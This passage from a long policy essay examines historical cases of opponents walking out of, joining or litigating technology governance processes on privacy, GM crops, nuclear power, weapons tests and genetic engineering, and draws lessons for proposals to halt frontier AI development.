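Privacy advocates had a better chance with measures that didn't need the advertisers' cooperation. Before he resigned, Mayer wrote code to make the Firefox browser block many tracking cookies. Apple's Safari browser began limiting tracking by default in 2017, and Firefox did so in 2019. Mayer went to work for the FCC's enforcement bureau in 2015.

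### Leaving just before the verdict

The German case is the most awkward for people who walk out, because the organiser accused those who left of doing so to avoid admitting that they had lost the argument. Between 1991 and 1993, Wolfgang van den Daele, a sociologist at the Social Science Research Center Berlin, ran an assessment of crops genetically modified to survive weedkillers. The federal research ministry paid for it, and between 50 and 60 people from industry, environmental groups, regulatory agencies and universities took part.

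The environmental groups had worried from the start that taking part would weaken protest and lend the crops legitimacy. Van den Daele, Pühler and Sukopp (1997) suggest in *Transgenic Herbicide-Resistant Crops* that the groups took part anyway because a refusal is hard to justify in public and because the assessment might have gone ahead with only the other side present.

At the first conference, the groups asked the organisers to start with the problem of weeds and compare ways of controlling them, including organic farming. This would have let participants ask whether anyone needed the new crops. The organisers instead started with the crops and asked what effects they would have. As a concession, they commissioned one report on weed control in organic farming, and the groups accepted this for the time being.

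A year before the assessment ended, one of the participating companies planned to apply for field trials of modified sugar beet. Most participants thought this would endanger the assessment, and the company agreed to wait until after the final conference. The risk that people would leave probably did some good, because the company still wanted the assessment to continue. But the organisers then postponed the conference by six months, and the company's promise ran out before the conference took place.

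Other companies also pressed ahead. According to Gill (1993), in *Partizipative Technikfolgenabschätzung*, the chemical company Ciba-Geigy had said at the outset that it would do without herbicide-resistant crops, then surprised the other participants with a press release about developing resistant soybeans with Monsanto. Gill had presented the criticisms of one group, the Gen-ethical Network, which left early on. He also writes that the draft conclusions filled a stack of paper about 20 centimetres high, some of which arrived at the last minute, and that the environmental groups, whose representatives were often unpaid, could not check it all.

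In June 1993 the groups announced at the start of the final conference that they were leaving. They offered to stay if they could have about 20% of the final report for a dissenting opinion and DM 50,000 to prepare it. The organisers replied that they had no money left, and that their coordinating committee had decided long before that nobody could attach a dissent to the report without discussion. The groups dropped their demands and left. Some academics and officials who shared their views stayed, and the conference went ahead. By the time the groups announced they were leaving, the experts had written their reports and the organisers had drafted the conclusions, so the groups had very little to bargain with.

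Van den Daele, in *Risk prevention and the political control of genetic engineering*, later argued that the critics could not defend their claim that genetic modification made plants especially risky. When that claim failed, he wrote, they objected that nobody needed the crops. He thought this showed the real dispute was about democratic control of new technology. In his view, the critics left the talks because they had campaigned on risk and did not want to say so publicly.

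His best evidence is a dispute about genes, which the critics seem to have lost. The Öko-Institut, an environmental research institute, claimed that inserting a foreign gene could disturb a plant's other genes in ways that natural changes could not. Geneticists answered that plants already contain "jumping genes", which move around and insert themselves at random. The organisers set out the exchange in 32 numbered steps. The institute relied on a publication by the geneticist Nina Fedoroff, but declined the organisers' offer to ask her what the evidence showed. By the organisers' account, the institute stopped defending the claim inside the assessment but kept making it outside.

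The opponents did better with another argument, which ended closer to a draw than a defeat. They argued that moving genes between unrelated species might give a plant an unfamiliar chemistry with unexpected side effects. Van den Daele accepted this in principle, but pointed out that ordinary crossing transfers many unknown genes at once, while engineering can transfer a single known one. He concluded that, in theory, modified plants were as likely to have fewer side effects than conventionally bred plants as to have more.

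The critics had raised the argument about need before they lost the one about risk. They asked to discuss it at the first conference, but the organisers chose an approach that left little room for it. The critics also had a practical reason to campaign on risk. Van den Daele and his colleagues explain that the authorities could ban a crop if somebody showed that it was dangerous, but not because its makers had failed to show that it was useful.

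Van den Daele was not neutral either. According to Gill, van den Daele told the final conference that he was no "political eunuch". He also called the groups' fundamental opposition to genetic engineering a political catastrophe and said he had wanted the assessment to talk them out of it. Gill criticised the process and may have picked the most damaging remarks, but an organiser who said anything like this could hardly expect the groups to trust his summaries.

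Still, the groups' timing made his accusation hard to answer. Van den Daele and his colleagues think it is legitimate to leave an unfair process, but not to leave a fair one because the results are disappointing. When a group leaves at the last conference, the public can't easily tell which it is doing. If the groups had left when the organisers refused to compare the crops with the alternatives, nobody could have said they were leaving to avoid the findings.

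### A dialogue that ministers cancelled

In November 2009 Britain's Food Standards Agency set up a steering group to plan a public dialogue on GM food, at a cost of about £500,000. Its members included Helen Wallace, director of the campaign group GeneWatch UK, and its vice-chair was Brian Wynne, a sociologist who studies how the public and scientists deal with each other. Wallace and Wynne resigned within a week of each other at the end of May 2010.

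Wallace resigned after reading documents released under freedom of information law. In one email, an industry body advised the agency to present GM "as part of a solution to feeding a growing population". Background papers for the steering group included a related argument that retailers might soon have to give up their GM-free policies because non-GM soya was in short supply. Wallace also quoted a bid to run the dialogue from the polling company Ipsos MORI, which disclosed that it was helping a seed and agrochemical business to improve its image and warned that campaigners might "hijack" the discussion. In her letter, reprinted in GMWatch's *FSA set to waste half a million plus on PR exercise* (2010), she called the dialogue a public relations exercise for the GM industry.

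Before he joined, Wynne had said he would not take part in a dialogue about "GM or not", because he thought the public should begin with the wider problem of how to feed people. He also pressed for months, without success, for officials to answer the public's questions during the dialogue instead of reading a summary afterwards. On 27 May, the agency's chair, Lord Rooker, told the steering group that the public was "anti-science" and that the dialogue was about GM. In his resignation letter, which appears in GMWatch's *New GM dialogue resignation welcomed* (2010), Wynne wrote that he would not lend his name to the process.

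Five groups outside the steering group, including Friends of the Earth and the Soil Association, then announced that they would boycott the dialogue and urge their supporters not to give it "any spurious legitimacy", according to their letter in GMWatch's *GM promoters turn dialogue into monologue* (2010). The agency told Fruitnet that it was "business as usual", but it still needed ministers' approval before it could sign a contract for the dialogue, according to a Guardian article reprinted in GMWatch's *BBC and Guardian on row over "GM propaganda"* (2010).

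Those ministers had taken office after a general election in May replaced the Labour government that requested the dialogue. In September the science minister, David Willetts, announced that the dialogue would not continue in its current form and that the government would review past dialogues instead. The announcement, *Science Minister underlines importance of public engagement at British Science Festival 2010* (Department for Business, Innovation & Skills, 2010), mentioned the change of government but not the resignations.

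The election may have mattered more than the walkout. The new government wanted to cut costs, as Cooper noted in the trade publication just-food, and had no reason to protect its predecessor's project. Without the resignations, though, ministers might have had to explain why they were cancelling a chance for the public to be heard. Two members of the steering group, one of them an expert on public dialogue, had given them an explanation by resigning.

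Neither Wallace nor Wynne wanted to prevent the public from discussing GM food. When just-food asked Wallace whether it was ironic that a public interest group had helped end a public dialogue, she said it wasn't, because a dialogue based on the assumption that GM imports were inevitable would have been counterproductive. She may have been right, but the public didn't get a better dialogue, and the government kept control of the decisions about GM food.

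### What the organisers could not do without

The outcomes differ mainly because the organisers depended on different people:

| Who left | What the organisers needed to succeed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Nine privacy advocates, 2015 | Companies willing to agree on a text | The talks ended a year later with a weak text |
| Jonathan Mayer, 2013 | Websites and advertisers willing to obey the signal | The working group carried on |
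| The advertisers, 2013 | The same websites and advertisers | The group carried on until 2019, but too few companies adopted its work |
| German environmental groups, 1993 | Expert reports, which they already had | The organisers finished and published their conclusions |
| Wallace and Wynne, 2010 | Public trust and ministers' approval | Ministers cancelled the dialogue within four months |

Critics' support mattered most in Britain. The dialogue there would have produced only an account of what the public thought, which would have been of little use if campaigners told people not to trust it. NTIA would have liked the privacy groups' approval too, but the companies could use their recommendations without it.

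The British critics also left while someone with the power to cancel the process still had a decision to make. If they had resigned six months later, the agency might already have signed the contract and spent much of the money. An outside authority can sometimes step in even after a process is over, as a British court did when Greenpeace challenged a government consultation on nuclear power. The German groups had no such authority to turn to and could appeal only to the newspapers.

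It also helped if outsiders could judge the complaint for themselves. Anyone could understand the privacy advocates' request about public streets, or read Wynne's account of what Rooker had said. The German groups' complaints about unfair summaries were harder to assess, because a journalist would have had to read much of the same paperwork. But a clear complaint was not enough by itself, since NTIA's talks continued anyway.

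Five exits are too few to establish a rule, and they leave out cases in which the convenor gave in to a threat to leave, since the group then stayed and there was no walkout to report. The postponed field trial in Germany is a small example of what such pressure can achieve. But even the exits that hurt a process did not stop the technology. Companies went on developing facial recognition, advertisers went on tracking people, and farmers in many countries planted herbicide-resistant crops. Where privacy advocates did restrict facial recognition, they did so through courts and city councils that had the power to block it.

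## Can safety rules bring a technology to a halt?

A nuclear power station costs billions of dollars, takes years to build and needs many permits. This has given its opponents more chances to stop it through rules than opponents of most technologies have had. They can push for rules that make reactors too expensive, or for a law that withholds permission until someone solves a problem the industry has put off. American opponents tried both in the 1970s and had more success with the second.

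### The emergency cooling hearings

Nuclear fuel keeps producing heat after a reactor shuts down. If a large pipe breaks and the cooling water escapes, the fuel can melt, so engineers install an emergency system that floods the core with water. By the late 1960s, reactors had grown so large that experts no longer trusted the building around them to contain a melted core. Public safety therefore depended heavily on emergency cooling.

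In late 1970 and early 1971, researchers for the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) tested the idea on a model core nine inches long. The AEC was the federal agency that both promoted and regulated nuclear power. Steam pressure kept the emergency water away from the core, and about 90% of it ran out through the same break as the original coolant. The model differed from a real reactor in many ways, so the result did not prove that real systems would fail. But the AEC tried to keep the news even from the congressional committee that oversaw it, according to a history published by the AEC's successor, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). In June 1971 the AEC issued interim rules on emergency cooling, hoping to settle the matter before it slowed licensing.

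When the news got out, critics called for a moratorium on licences and the closure of the 11 plants then operating. The Union of Concerned Scientists (UCS), a group founded two years earlier to protest against the misuse of technology, called the interim rules "operationally vague and meaningless". The AEC did not want to repeat the dispute over every new plant, so in January 1972 it opened a single national hearing.

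Sixty citizens' groups joined forces for the hearing on the cooling rule, with the Union of Concerned Scientists (UCS) providing technical expertise. They faced the staff of the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the four American reactor manufacturers and a consortium of 18 utilities. The board that heard the evidence consisted of AEC employees. It could tighten the rule but could not decide whether the country should have reactors, the same limit that Young's activists objected to in the welfare council. But the critics could cross-examine officials for days on end, which few advisory panels allow.

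The hearings took 135 days over a year and a half and filled more than 22,000 pages. They made front-page news and revealed that the AEC's own experts disagreed about whether the interim rules were adequate. *Assessment of Emergency Core Cooling Systems* (Ford and Kendall, 1974), UCS's account of the hearings, called them a watershed because no earlier hearing had let the public examine how the AEC made its safety policy.

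The rule itself changed much less. The NRC's history calls the revisions small but important. One lowered the maximum temperature allowed for the metal tubes around the fuel in an accident from 2,300 to 2,200 degrees Fahrenheit. The campaigner Ralph Nader asked for twenty plants to close or run at lower power because of doubts about their cooling. The AEC refused, and the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the refusal in *Nader v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1975).

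If the groups wanted only a stricter rule, they gained little from eighteen months' work. They had more success with disclosure. The hearings damaged the AEC's credibility, and in 1974 Congress split the agency in two, separating regulation from promotion as critics had demanded. The split was a mixed victory, because President Nixon had asked for a new agency partly to license plants faster during the energy crisis.

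The AEC conceded far more on routine radiation. In 1969 John Gofman and Arthur Tamplin, two scientists at one of its own laboratories, demanded that it cut the permitted exposure by a factor of ten. In 1971 the AEC proposed design targets that would cut permitted releases by a factor of about 100, partly to reassure the public and weaken its critics' appeal. By then Gofman and Tamplin were asking for no releases at all, which the AEC did not consider. The industry protested against the targets, but most plants already released less than 3% of what the old limits allowed, and the change did not slow construction.

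### How much did the rules cost?

American utilities eventually cancelled more than 100 of the reactors they had ordered. Regulation pushed by opponents may seem to explain this, because costs rose steeply. Van Doren writes in *Nuclear Power* that for the 107 American plants built between 1967 and 1978, costs more than doubled each time the country's total nuclear capacity doubled. In most industries, costs fall as producers gain experience.

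*Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) examines the causes of cost overruns using five decades of construction data. Later plants built to an existing design cost more than the first one. Changes in safety rules explain only some of the excess, according to MIT's *Study identifies reasons for soaring nuclear plant cost overruns in the U.S.* More than half of the rise between 1976 and 1987 came from "soft" costs such as supervising workers. The cost of containment buildings more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, "due only in part to safety regulations", according to the study's abstract as reprinted by the energy economists' association IAEE. Workers on recent plants were up to 13 times less productive than the industry had expected.

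These categories overlap. A foreman's wages count as a soft cost even if he is there because an inspector wants every weld documented. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, notes that new standards sometimes forced builders to redo work mid-project at great expense. But it concludes that the effect of the rules is hard to separate from the effects of bad management and poor design.

Opponents did not cause all of the rules. Two accidents would each have led regulators to write new ones even if UCS had never existed. In 1975 a technician at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama used a lit candle to look for air leaks and set fire to the electrical cables. The fire burned for more than seven hours and nearly disabled the safety equipment of one reactor. In 1979, at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, the emergency cooling started as designed, but the operators misread their instruments and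 cut the flow to a trickle, and about half the core melted.

Utilities also had less need for new plants. Demand for electricity had been doubling about every ten years, but its growth slowed sharply after the 1973 oil crisis, and high interest rates made slow projects ruinous. So opponents explain part of the safety rules, the rules explain part of the rise in costs, and the costs explain part of the decline. If each share were a half, opponents would account for an eighth of the decline. Nobody has measured the shares, but because they multiply, there is reason to distrust any claim that opponents deserve most of the credit or blame.

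High costs also deter only buyers who have a cheaper alternative. France's state-owned utility built more than 50 reactors in roughly the same period because the government had decided the country needed them. Halt advocates who hope that red tape will make frontier AI too expensive to build should expect AI companies to act more like France than like an American utility, because those companies expect enormous profits.

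### A condition that nobody has met

In June 1976, Californians voted on Proposition 15, which its supporters described as a safety measure and its opponents as a shutdown in disguise. It would have allowed nuclear plants only if the law guaranteed full compensation after an accident and two-thirds of the state legislature found that reactors and their waste were safe. The first condition required removing a federal cap of $560 million on compensation. If either condition was not met, existing plants would have had to reduce their output in steps. According to *Fallout from the California Nuclear Initiative* (Environmental Law Reporter, 1976), continued failure to meet the conditions would have barred new construction after June 1979 and closed the last plant by 1987.

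Six days before the vote on Proposition 15, the legislature passed three milder bills that would take effect only if voters rejected the proposition. Most utilities supported the bills in the hope of defeating the proposition, according to San Diego State University's *San Diego Gas and Electric, Sundesert Nuclear Power Plant Collection*.

The proposition lost by 67.5% to 32.5%, according to UC Law San Francisco. The Environmental Law Reporter suggested that the bills may have persuaded undecided voters that the harsher measure was unnecessary, an example of the crowding out that experimenters have since tried to measure. But the bills would have had to change more than a million votes in under a week to decide the result. Money probably mattered more, because the industry had about $7 million to spend and the proposition's supporters had $1 million. Voters also seem to have found the proposition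 too drastic, according to *California's Proposition 15*, an analysis by Pacific Gas and Electric, a utility that had campaigned against it.

The milder laws amounted to a conditional halt. The most important one bars the state's Energy Commission from certifying a new nuclear plant until it finds that the responsible federal agency has approved a demonstrated method of permanently disposing of high-level waste. The Commission must then send its finding to the legislature, and the halt continues for another 100 legislative days, during which either house can reject the finding. If the Commission makes the same finding again, the legislature can overrule it only by passing a statute. A companion law set a similar condition for reprocessing used fuel. Plants already running or well under construction were exempt.

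Within two years, the rules the utilities had supported stopped one of their own projects. San Diego Gas & Electric had bought desert land for a $3 billion nuclear plant called Sundesert and asked for an exemption. The state senate voted 21 to 10 in favour, but an assembly committee refused in 1978, and the project ended. California has not approved a new nuclear plant since.

Two utilities sued, arguing that only the federal government could regulate nuclear safety. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled against them in *Pacific Gas & Electric v. State Energy Resources Conservation and Development Commission* (1983). It agreed that a state may not halt construction because it thinks reactors are unsafe, but held that a state may do so on economic grounds. Without a permanent place for waste, storage pools could fill up and force plants to close, and nobody could estimate what disposal would cost.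 The committee that proposed the laws had described the waste problem as largely economic, and the Court accepted this explanation without examining legislators' actual motives.

Proposition 15 would have been more vulnerable in court because it required California to judge safety for itself. The milder law depended only on whether an approved method of disposal existed. Opponents who feared radiation therefore got a more durable halt from a law that did not mention radiation. This is a good reason to have lawyers help draft a halt, since campaigners who insist on including their own reasons in the text can make it easier to overturn.

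A drawback of the compromise was that it exempted both reactors at Diablo Canyon, on the coast. They opened in 1985 and 1986, about when Proposition 15 would have been closing the state's last plants, and the law now lets them run until 2029 and 2030.

### A seat on the German waste commission

Germany invited opponents of nuclear power to discuss waste after they had won the argument over reactors. In 2011, after the Fukushima disaster in Japan, parliament voted to close every nuclear plant, and the last three shut in April 2023. In 2013 parliament passed a law on choosing a permanent site for the waste, then set up a commission to review the law and propose criteria for the search.

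Opponents judged the process largely by what it would do about Gorleben, a salt dome in Lower Saxony that politicians had picked in 1977 and local people had fought ever since. Environmental groups first declined to join the commission because they objected to the law (Röscheisen, 2014, *Beteiligung der Zivilgesellschaft an Endlager-Kommission*). The following March, more than 200 representatives of environmental and anti-nuclear groups met in Berlin to argue again about whether to join (Strahlentelex, 2014). BUND, one of the country's largest environmental organisations, then took a seat. Greenpeace, the anti-nuclear group .ausgestrahlt and the citizens' initiative from the Gorleben area stayed out.

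The opponents who refused to join the commission would not even attend a hearing in November 2014. They said they did not trust the commission and objected that energy companies such as E.ON had seats on it, according to *Boykott der Endlagerkommission?*, a question from two state legislators (Nacke and Bäumer, 2014). The local initiative, Bürgerinitiative Umweltschutz Lüchow-Dannenberg, later called the arrangement absurd because parliament had already passed the law on which the commission was supposed to build a consensus.

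BUND stayed on the commission to the end, and its representative, Klaus Brunsmeier, cast the only vote against the report, which the commission adopted by 14 votes to one in June 2016 (Bundestag, 2016). BUND complained that the report left unclear which kinds of waste the site was for, that citizens could not go to court after the first phase of the search, and that Gorleben remained a candidate. BUND acted much like Fisher's legislator, who works on the amendments and then votes against the bill.

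The groups that had refused to join the commission thought its report had proved them right. .ausgestrahlt's *Außer Spesen nichts gewesen* (roughly "nothing gained but expenses") listed demands that the commission had not met, beginning with an end to Gorleben. The local initiative cited BUND's dissent as evidence that it had been right to stay away. This was a little ungenerous, because BUND could dissent officially only by taking part.

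In September 2020 the federal company in charge of the search published a list of 90 areas with suitable geology, covering more than half of Germany. It left out Gorleben because, among other weaknesses, it found that the rock above the salt offered too little protection. The company had applied criteria that the commission recommended and parliament enacted in 2017. These criteria excluded Gorleben, although some activists had called the commission a fig leaf for forcing the site through. BUND can't take credit for the result either, because the commission had rejected its request to rule the site out. Forty years of local protest had probably made it hard for any government to choose Gorleben without strong scientific support, which the site lacked under the criteria.

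BUND also risked less than most opponents who join such a body. The existing waste had to go somewhere, and although BUND's membership could make the search for a site look fair, it could hardly help anyone build a reactor, because parliament had already decided to close them all.

### A British victory in court

British opponents had no such decision to rely on. In 2003 the government had promised "the fullest public consultation" before any decision to build new nuclear plants. It consulted in 2006 and came out in favour of building them, and Greenpeace took it to court. In February 2007 a High Court judge, Jeremy Sullivan, ruled that the process had been "seriously flawed". The consultation paper contained too little on cost and waste for anyone to respond intelligently, and the government had published important material only after the consultation closed.

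The judge could order ministers to consult properly, but he had no power to choose the country's energy policy. Tony Blair, then prime minister, said at once that the ruling would change the consultation but not the policy. The government started a new consultation in May. In July, while it was still running, Blair's successor, Gordon Brown, told Parliament that the government had decided to continue with nuclear power. Greenpeace and other environmental groups withdrew in September, saying that the consultation was a sham and its materials misleading. A market research standards board later upheld part of Greenpeace's complaint about those materials.

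None of this stopped the programme. The government approved new reactors in January 2008, less than a year after losing in court, and construction of Hinkley Point C, the first new plant in a generation, went ahead in 2016. A fuller consultation may have helped, because it was harder to challenge. The long delay before building began had much more to do with the difficulty of paying for the plant.

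In Germany, Greenpeace stayed out of a commission and got much of what it wanted. In Britain, it sued, took part and then walked out, and lost. The main difference was that German voters and politicians had turned against nuclear reactors, while British ministers had not.

### The bomb tests move underground

The campaign against nuclear weapons tests won a much bigger concession from governments. In the 1950s, American and Soviet tests spread radioactive fallout around the world, and scientists found strontium-90 from the fallout in milk and children's teeth. Groups such as the National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy (SANE) and Women Strike for Peace demanded an end to all tests, which many of them saw as a first step towards disarmament.

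In August 1963 the campaigners got the Partial Test Ban Treaty, in which the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The three countries could still test underground, because they had not agreed on how many inspections were needed to tell small explosions from earthquakes. SANE's co-founder Norman Cousins had carried messages between President Kennedy and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev, and then helped organise the public campaign for ratification. The Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19, after Kennedy had promised the military a vigorous programme of underground tests.

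The treaty was a great success as a health measure. The three governments never tested in the atmosphere again, and fallout declined, although France and China did not sign and continued atmospheric testing until 1974 and 1980, respectively. But the treaty did very little to limit weapons development. The United States and the Soviet Union had carried out about 520 tests by the end of 1962, and did about 1,220 more before they stopped in the early 1990s.

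The movement shrank quickly. The historian Paul Boyer, in *From Activism to Apathy* (1984), reported that 64% of Americans named nuclear war as the country's most urgent problem in 1959 and 16% did in 1964. He thought the treaty was one cause, because it gave people the impression that the danger had passed and put the explosions out of sight. He also blamed the Vietnam War, which drew activists away. Relief after the Cuban missile crisis would have calmed many people even without a treaty. Governments did not agree on a treaty banning all tests until 1996, and it has never entered into force.

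Mothers who feared strontium in their children's milk had good reason to stop marching once the strontium began to disappear. They had been the most persuasive part of a campaign that also wanted disarmament, and those who cared mainly about disarmament could not draw large crowds without them. But it would be wrong to blame SANE for accepting the treaty, because the alternative may well have been more fallout and no treaty.

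### Who can satisfy the condition

American reactor builders could meet the cooling rule by themselves. They calculated how hot the fuel would get in an accident, changed the design or lowered the power if it would get too hot, and received their licence. A utility couldn't meet California's condition alone, however much it spent on its plant, because the federal government had to approve a way to dispose of the waste and state officials had to agree that the method existed. Federal law required the government to start collecting used fuel by 1998, but the government never opened the site it chose at Yucca Mountain in Nevada.

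West Germany shows how much depends on the wording. It too linked reactor licences to waste disposal in the 1970s, but from 1980 officials accepted progress in exploring Gorleben as sufficient, and reactors went ahead with no permanent site for their waste. "Progress" is something a government can nearly always report. (The Sanders and Casar bill on AI is open to a similar problem, since a regulator could end the pause by finishing its rules.)

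A condition that nobody meets will eventually look like a ban, and its critics will say so. In 2026 New Jersey's governor, Mikie Sherrill, signed a repeal of the state's 1973 nuclear waste law, which her office called "an outdated standard that cannot be met", according to Bloomberg Government's *NJ Opens Door to Nuclear, as NY Lawmakers Weigh Hitting Pause*. Kaufman's *New Jersey becomes second state this year to lift its nuclear moratorium* reports that New Jersey was the sixth state in ten years to repeal its moratorium completely.

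California's halt has survived so far. Legislators have tried to repeal or loosen it since at least 2008, and LegiScan's *CA AB305* (2025) shows that one such bill died in January 2026. As AI drove up demand for electricity, legislators next proposed AB 2647, which would have let the state approve newer reactor designs, according to Bloomberg Government's *California Reconsiders Nuclear Amid AI Power Supply Crunch* (2026). By May its sponsors had turned it into a bill to study what new reactors could contribute. Governor Gavin Newsom signed that version on 30 September, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs legislation to accelerate California's fusion industry* (2026).

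The halt's defenders had to decide how to respond to a study that might be used to end it. The Sierra Club's California branch and UCS, the group from the cooling hearings, opposed the bill calling for the study, according to Sierra Daily News' *Committee to Bridge the Gap Supports California Nuclear Moratorium*. Opponents also asked the legislature to improve the study by allowing more time and counting costs more fully. The California Senate Committee on Energy, Utilities and Communications agreed in its analysis of the bill, *AB 2647* (2026), that the deadline was too short and that the study should include the cost of guarding the waste. Opponents could help with little risk to the halt because it stays in force during the study, and a favourable study will not lift it unless legislators also change the law or somebody finds a place for the waste.

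## Does writing safety rules settle that the technology will go ahead?

A common objection to writing safety rules is that nobody drafts conditions for using a technology unless they already expect people to use it. Cases like that of the American biologists who paused some genetic experiments in 1974 support this objection, because the meeting at which they agreed on safety rules also ended most of the pause. In California, by contrast, officials can study new reactors while the halt on building them stays in force. Within biotechnology, the objection fits some episodes much better than others.

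### Biologists end their own pause

In July 1974 the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking biologists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment with recombinant DNA, which scientists make by joining pieces of DNA from different organisms. One kind would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would put DNA from animal viruses, some of which cause tumours, into bacteria. Biologists usually worked with *E. coli*, which lives in the human gut, so Berg's group feared that an altered strain might escape and spread.

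The group never proposed a permanent ban. In the same letter they asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, to consider writing guidelines, and they called for an international meeting early the next year.

That meeting opened in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. *Money and murder* (Cobb, 2025) recounts that about 150 people came. Most were American scientists, and the others included 16 journalists and people from companies and government agencies. The biologist David Baltimore, one of the organisers, told them at the start that they would leave aside biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes. The Scientist's *Reconsidering Asilomar* reports that they hoped to write guidelines that would let the science proceed without undue risk.

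After three days of argument, most of the participants agreed to match the precautions to the danger. Riskier experiments would need better-sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them. Biologists would still put off a few of the most dangerous experiments but could resume the rest.

Science for the People, an organisation of left-wing scientists, had sent the meeting an open letter. The group did not trust the biologists who wanted to do these experiments to be the only ones regulating them, and compared the arrangement to asking tobacco companies to limit cigarettes. It wanted the people who would be exposed first, including technicians and students, to share in the decisions.

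NIH issued its guidelines in June 1976. They set four levels of physical containment, from an ordinary bench (P1) to a sealed laboratory with airlocks (P4), and prohibited several kinds of experiment, including the deliberate release of altered organisms. NIH began to loosen the rules in 1978, and by the early 1980s most experiments needed only routine precautions.

Admirers of Asilomar see it as a rare act of self-restraint, because ambitious scientists stopped promising work before it had hurt anyone. They can also defend the later loosening of the rules. When NIH scientists put the DNA of a mouse tumour virus into bacteria and gave the bacteria to mice, the mice hardly ever became infected. Biologists have now used recombinant DNA for half a century without causing a known epidemic.

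Critics answer that this record covers only the danger the organisers chose to discuss. Specialists in containment could judge whether a bacterium would escape from a laboratory, but not whether companies should own altered organisms or whether parents should choose their children's genes. I think the critics are right that the organisers narrowed the discussion, but it doesn't follow that the guidelines caused the research to resume.

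 Berg's group had wanted both from the start, and would probably have gone back to work under some set of rules whoever wrote them.

The guidelines have lasted, though NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposed replacing them with a policy that covers all biohazards and cuts "red tape for low-risk research".

### Nine residents of Cambridge

On the day NIH issued the guidelines, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held a public hearing on a laboratory that Harvard planned to build for such research. At a second hearing in July, the council voted 5–4 for a three-month "good faith" moratorium on experiments that needed either of the two highest containment levels, as Science for the People's *Current Opinion* reported. The council later extended the moratorium.

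The council also set up a review board. Some people had suggested filling it with supporters, opponents and neutral citizens, but the city manager, James Sullivan, thought this would set its members against each other. Instead, he named nine residents who were not scientists in the field and asked them to recommend whether Cambridge should permit the research at all, according to Cramer's *Sullivan Names Nine Residents To Sit On DNA Review Panel*. Unlike Young's welfare council, the board could therefore say no.

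In January 1977 the board recommended allowing the research, with conditions. Dalton wrote in *DNA, Eventually* that the board's chairman, Daniel Hayes, was the only person at the council meeting with a real reason to be pleased. The Harvard biologist George Wald still opposed the research, and the mayor, Alfred Vellucci, had wanted to extend the moratorium by 90 days but got only 30. Vellucci then proposed a complete ban, but the council rejected it and made the board's recommendations law (Dalton, *City Council Approves DNA Research*).

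The city's rules were stricter than NIH's. They required safety training for workers and a representative for laboratory technicians on the committees that oversaw the research, according to the National Library of Medicine. This was close to what Science for the People had asked for at Asilomar. The rules also applied to private companies, whereas NIH could bind only the institutions it funded.

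The Cambridge case counts against the view that the framing of a question decides the answer. The residents on its board heard both sides for months and could have recommended a ban, but chose not to. Sullivan had kept supporters off the board as well as opponents, which weakens the objection that opponents were excluded.

The result was also good for the industry. Cambridge Day, 50 years later, credits the debate with leading to the biotechnology boom in the city's Kendall Square. Harvard and MIT would have attracted companies anyway, but a company could now find out what the city required before it signed a lease. Opponents who win strict rules will probably help the industry somewhat in this way, because investors often dislike uncertainty more than inspections.

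### A "pathway" for editing embryos

Asilomar's organisers had set aside the alteration of human genes, but it became urgent in November 2018, when the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the DNA of embryos to make the children resistant to HIV, and that twin girls had been born. This is called *heritable genome editing* because the children can pass the changes on to their descendants.

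The following March, the geneticist Eric Lander and 17 colleagues called in the journal *Nature* for a moratorium on clinical uses. The group included Emmanuelle Charpentier and Feng Zhang, who helped develop the editing tool CRISPR. It suggested that countries allow no such uses for a fixed period, perhaps five years. After that, a country could go ahead if it gave public notice, discussed its plans with other countries and found broad agreement at home.

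The US National Academies of Medicine and of Sciences and Britain's Royal Society set up a commission of 18 members from 10 countries. Its task was to define the criteria that scientists would have to meet before anyone could consider clinical use of heritable genome editing (Royal Society's *Heritable genome editing not yet ready to be tried safely and effectively* (2020)). The sponsors wanted a "responsible pathway for clinical use", as quoted in BioNews' critique of the result, *A pathway to nowhere*.

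Critics objected that setting out a pathway to embryo editing implies that it will go ahead. Someone who thinks nobody should edit embryos has little to offer a group that is working out which embryos to edit first. The sponsors could reply that they had asked for a framework only in case society approved of the practice. The National Academies' *Heritable Human Genome Editing* (2020) argues that a country that approved it would need such a framework.

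But the condition changed during the commission's work. The Center for Genetics and Society's *Genome-Edited Babies* compares two versions of the commission's task. In the original, the commission would consider ethical as well as technical requirements, in case "society" found heritable editing acceptable. In the final version, the framework was to be used if "a country" found it acceptable. One permissive government could meet the second condition even if most of the world objected. The commission also treated the wider ethical and social questions as outside its task, so it left the case against the practice to others.

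The commission said in its September 2020 report that nobody should try to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo until scientists could reliably make precise changes without causing unwanted ones. Scientists could not yet do this. The International Science Council records that the commission also recommended extensive public discussion before any country decided whether to permit the practice.

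If a country went ahead, the commission would limit the first uses to serious diseases caused by a single gene. Doctors could change the harmful version of the gene only to one that is common in healthy people. Parents would qualify only if they had little or no chance of having a healthy child related to both of them, for instance because both had sickle cell disease. Most couples who carry a genetic disease would not qualify, because doctors can already test their embryos and pick an unaffected one. The commission added that meeting its criteria "would not be sufficient to proceed" without regulation and public debate (Medical Xpress (2020)).

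The commission and Lander's group disagreed less in practice than in their language. Both wanted no clinical use for now and would eventually let countries decide for themselves. The commission did not call for a moratorium, but Jennifer Doudna, who shared a Nobel Prize with Charpentier for CRISPR, concluded from its report that there must be no clinical use "at this time" (International Science Council).

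The difference matters more to people who oppose heritable editing on principle. Most of the commission's reasons for waiting are technical obstacles that laboratories can remove. Once they do, an opponent who has relied on the report will need a new argument, while supporters can cite a published list of acceptable first uses. Lander's group would at least have required a government to explain why it was ending a moratorium.

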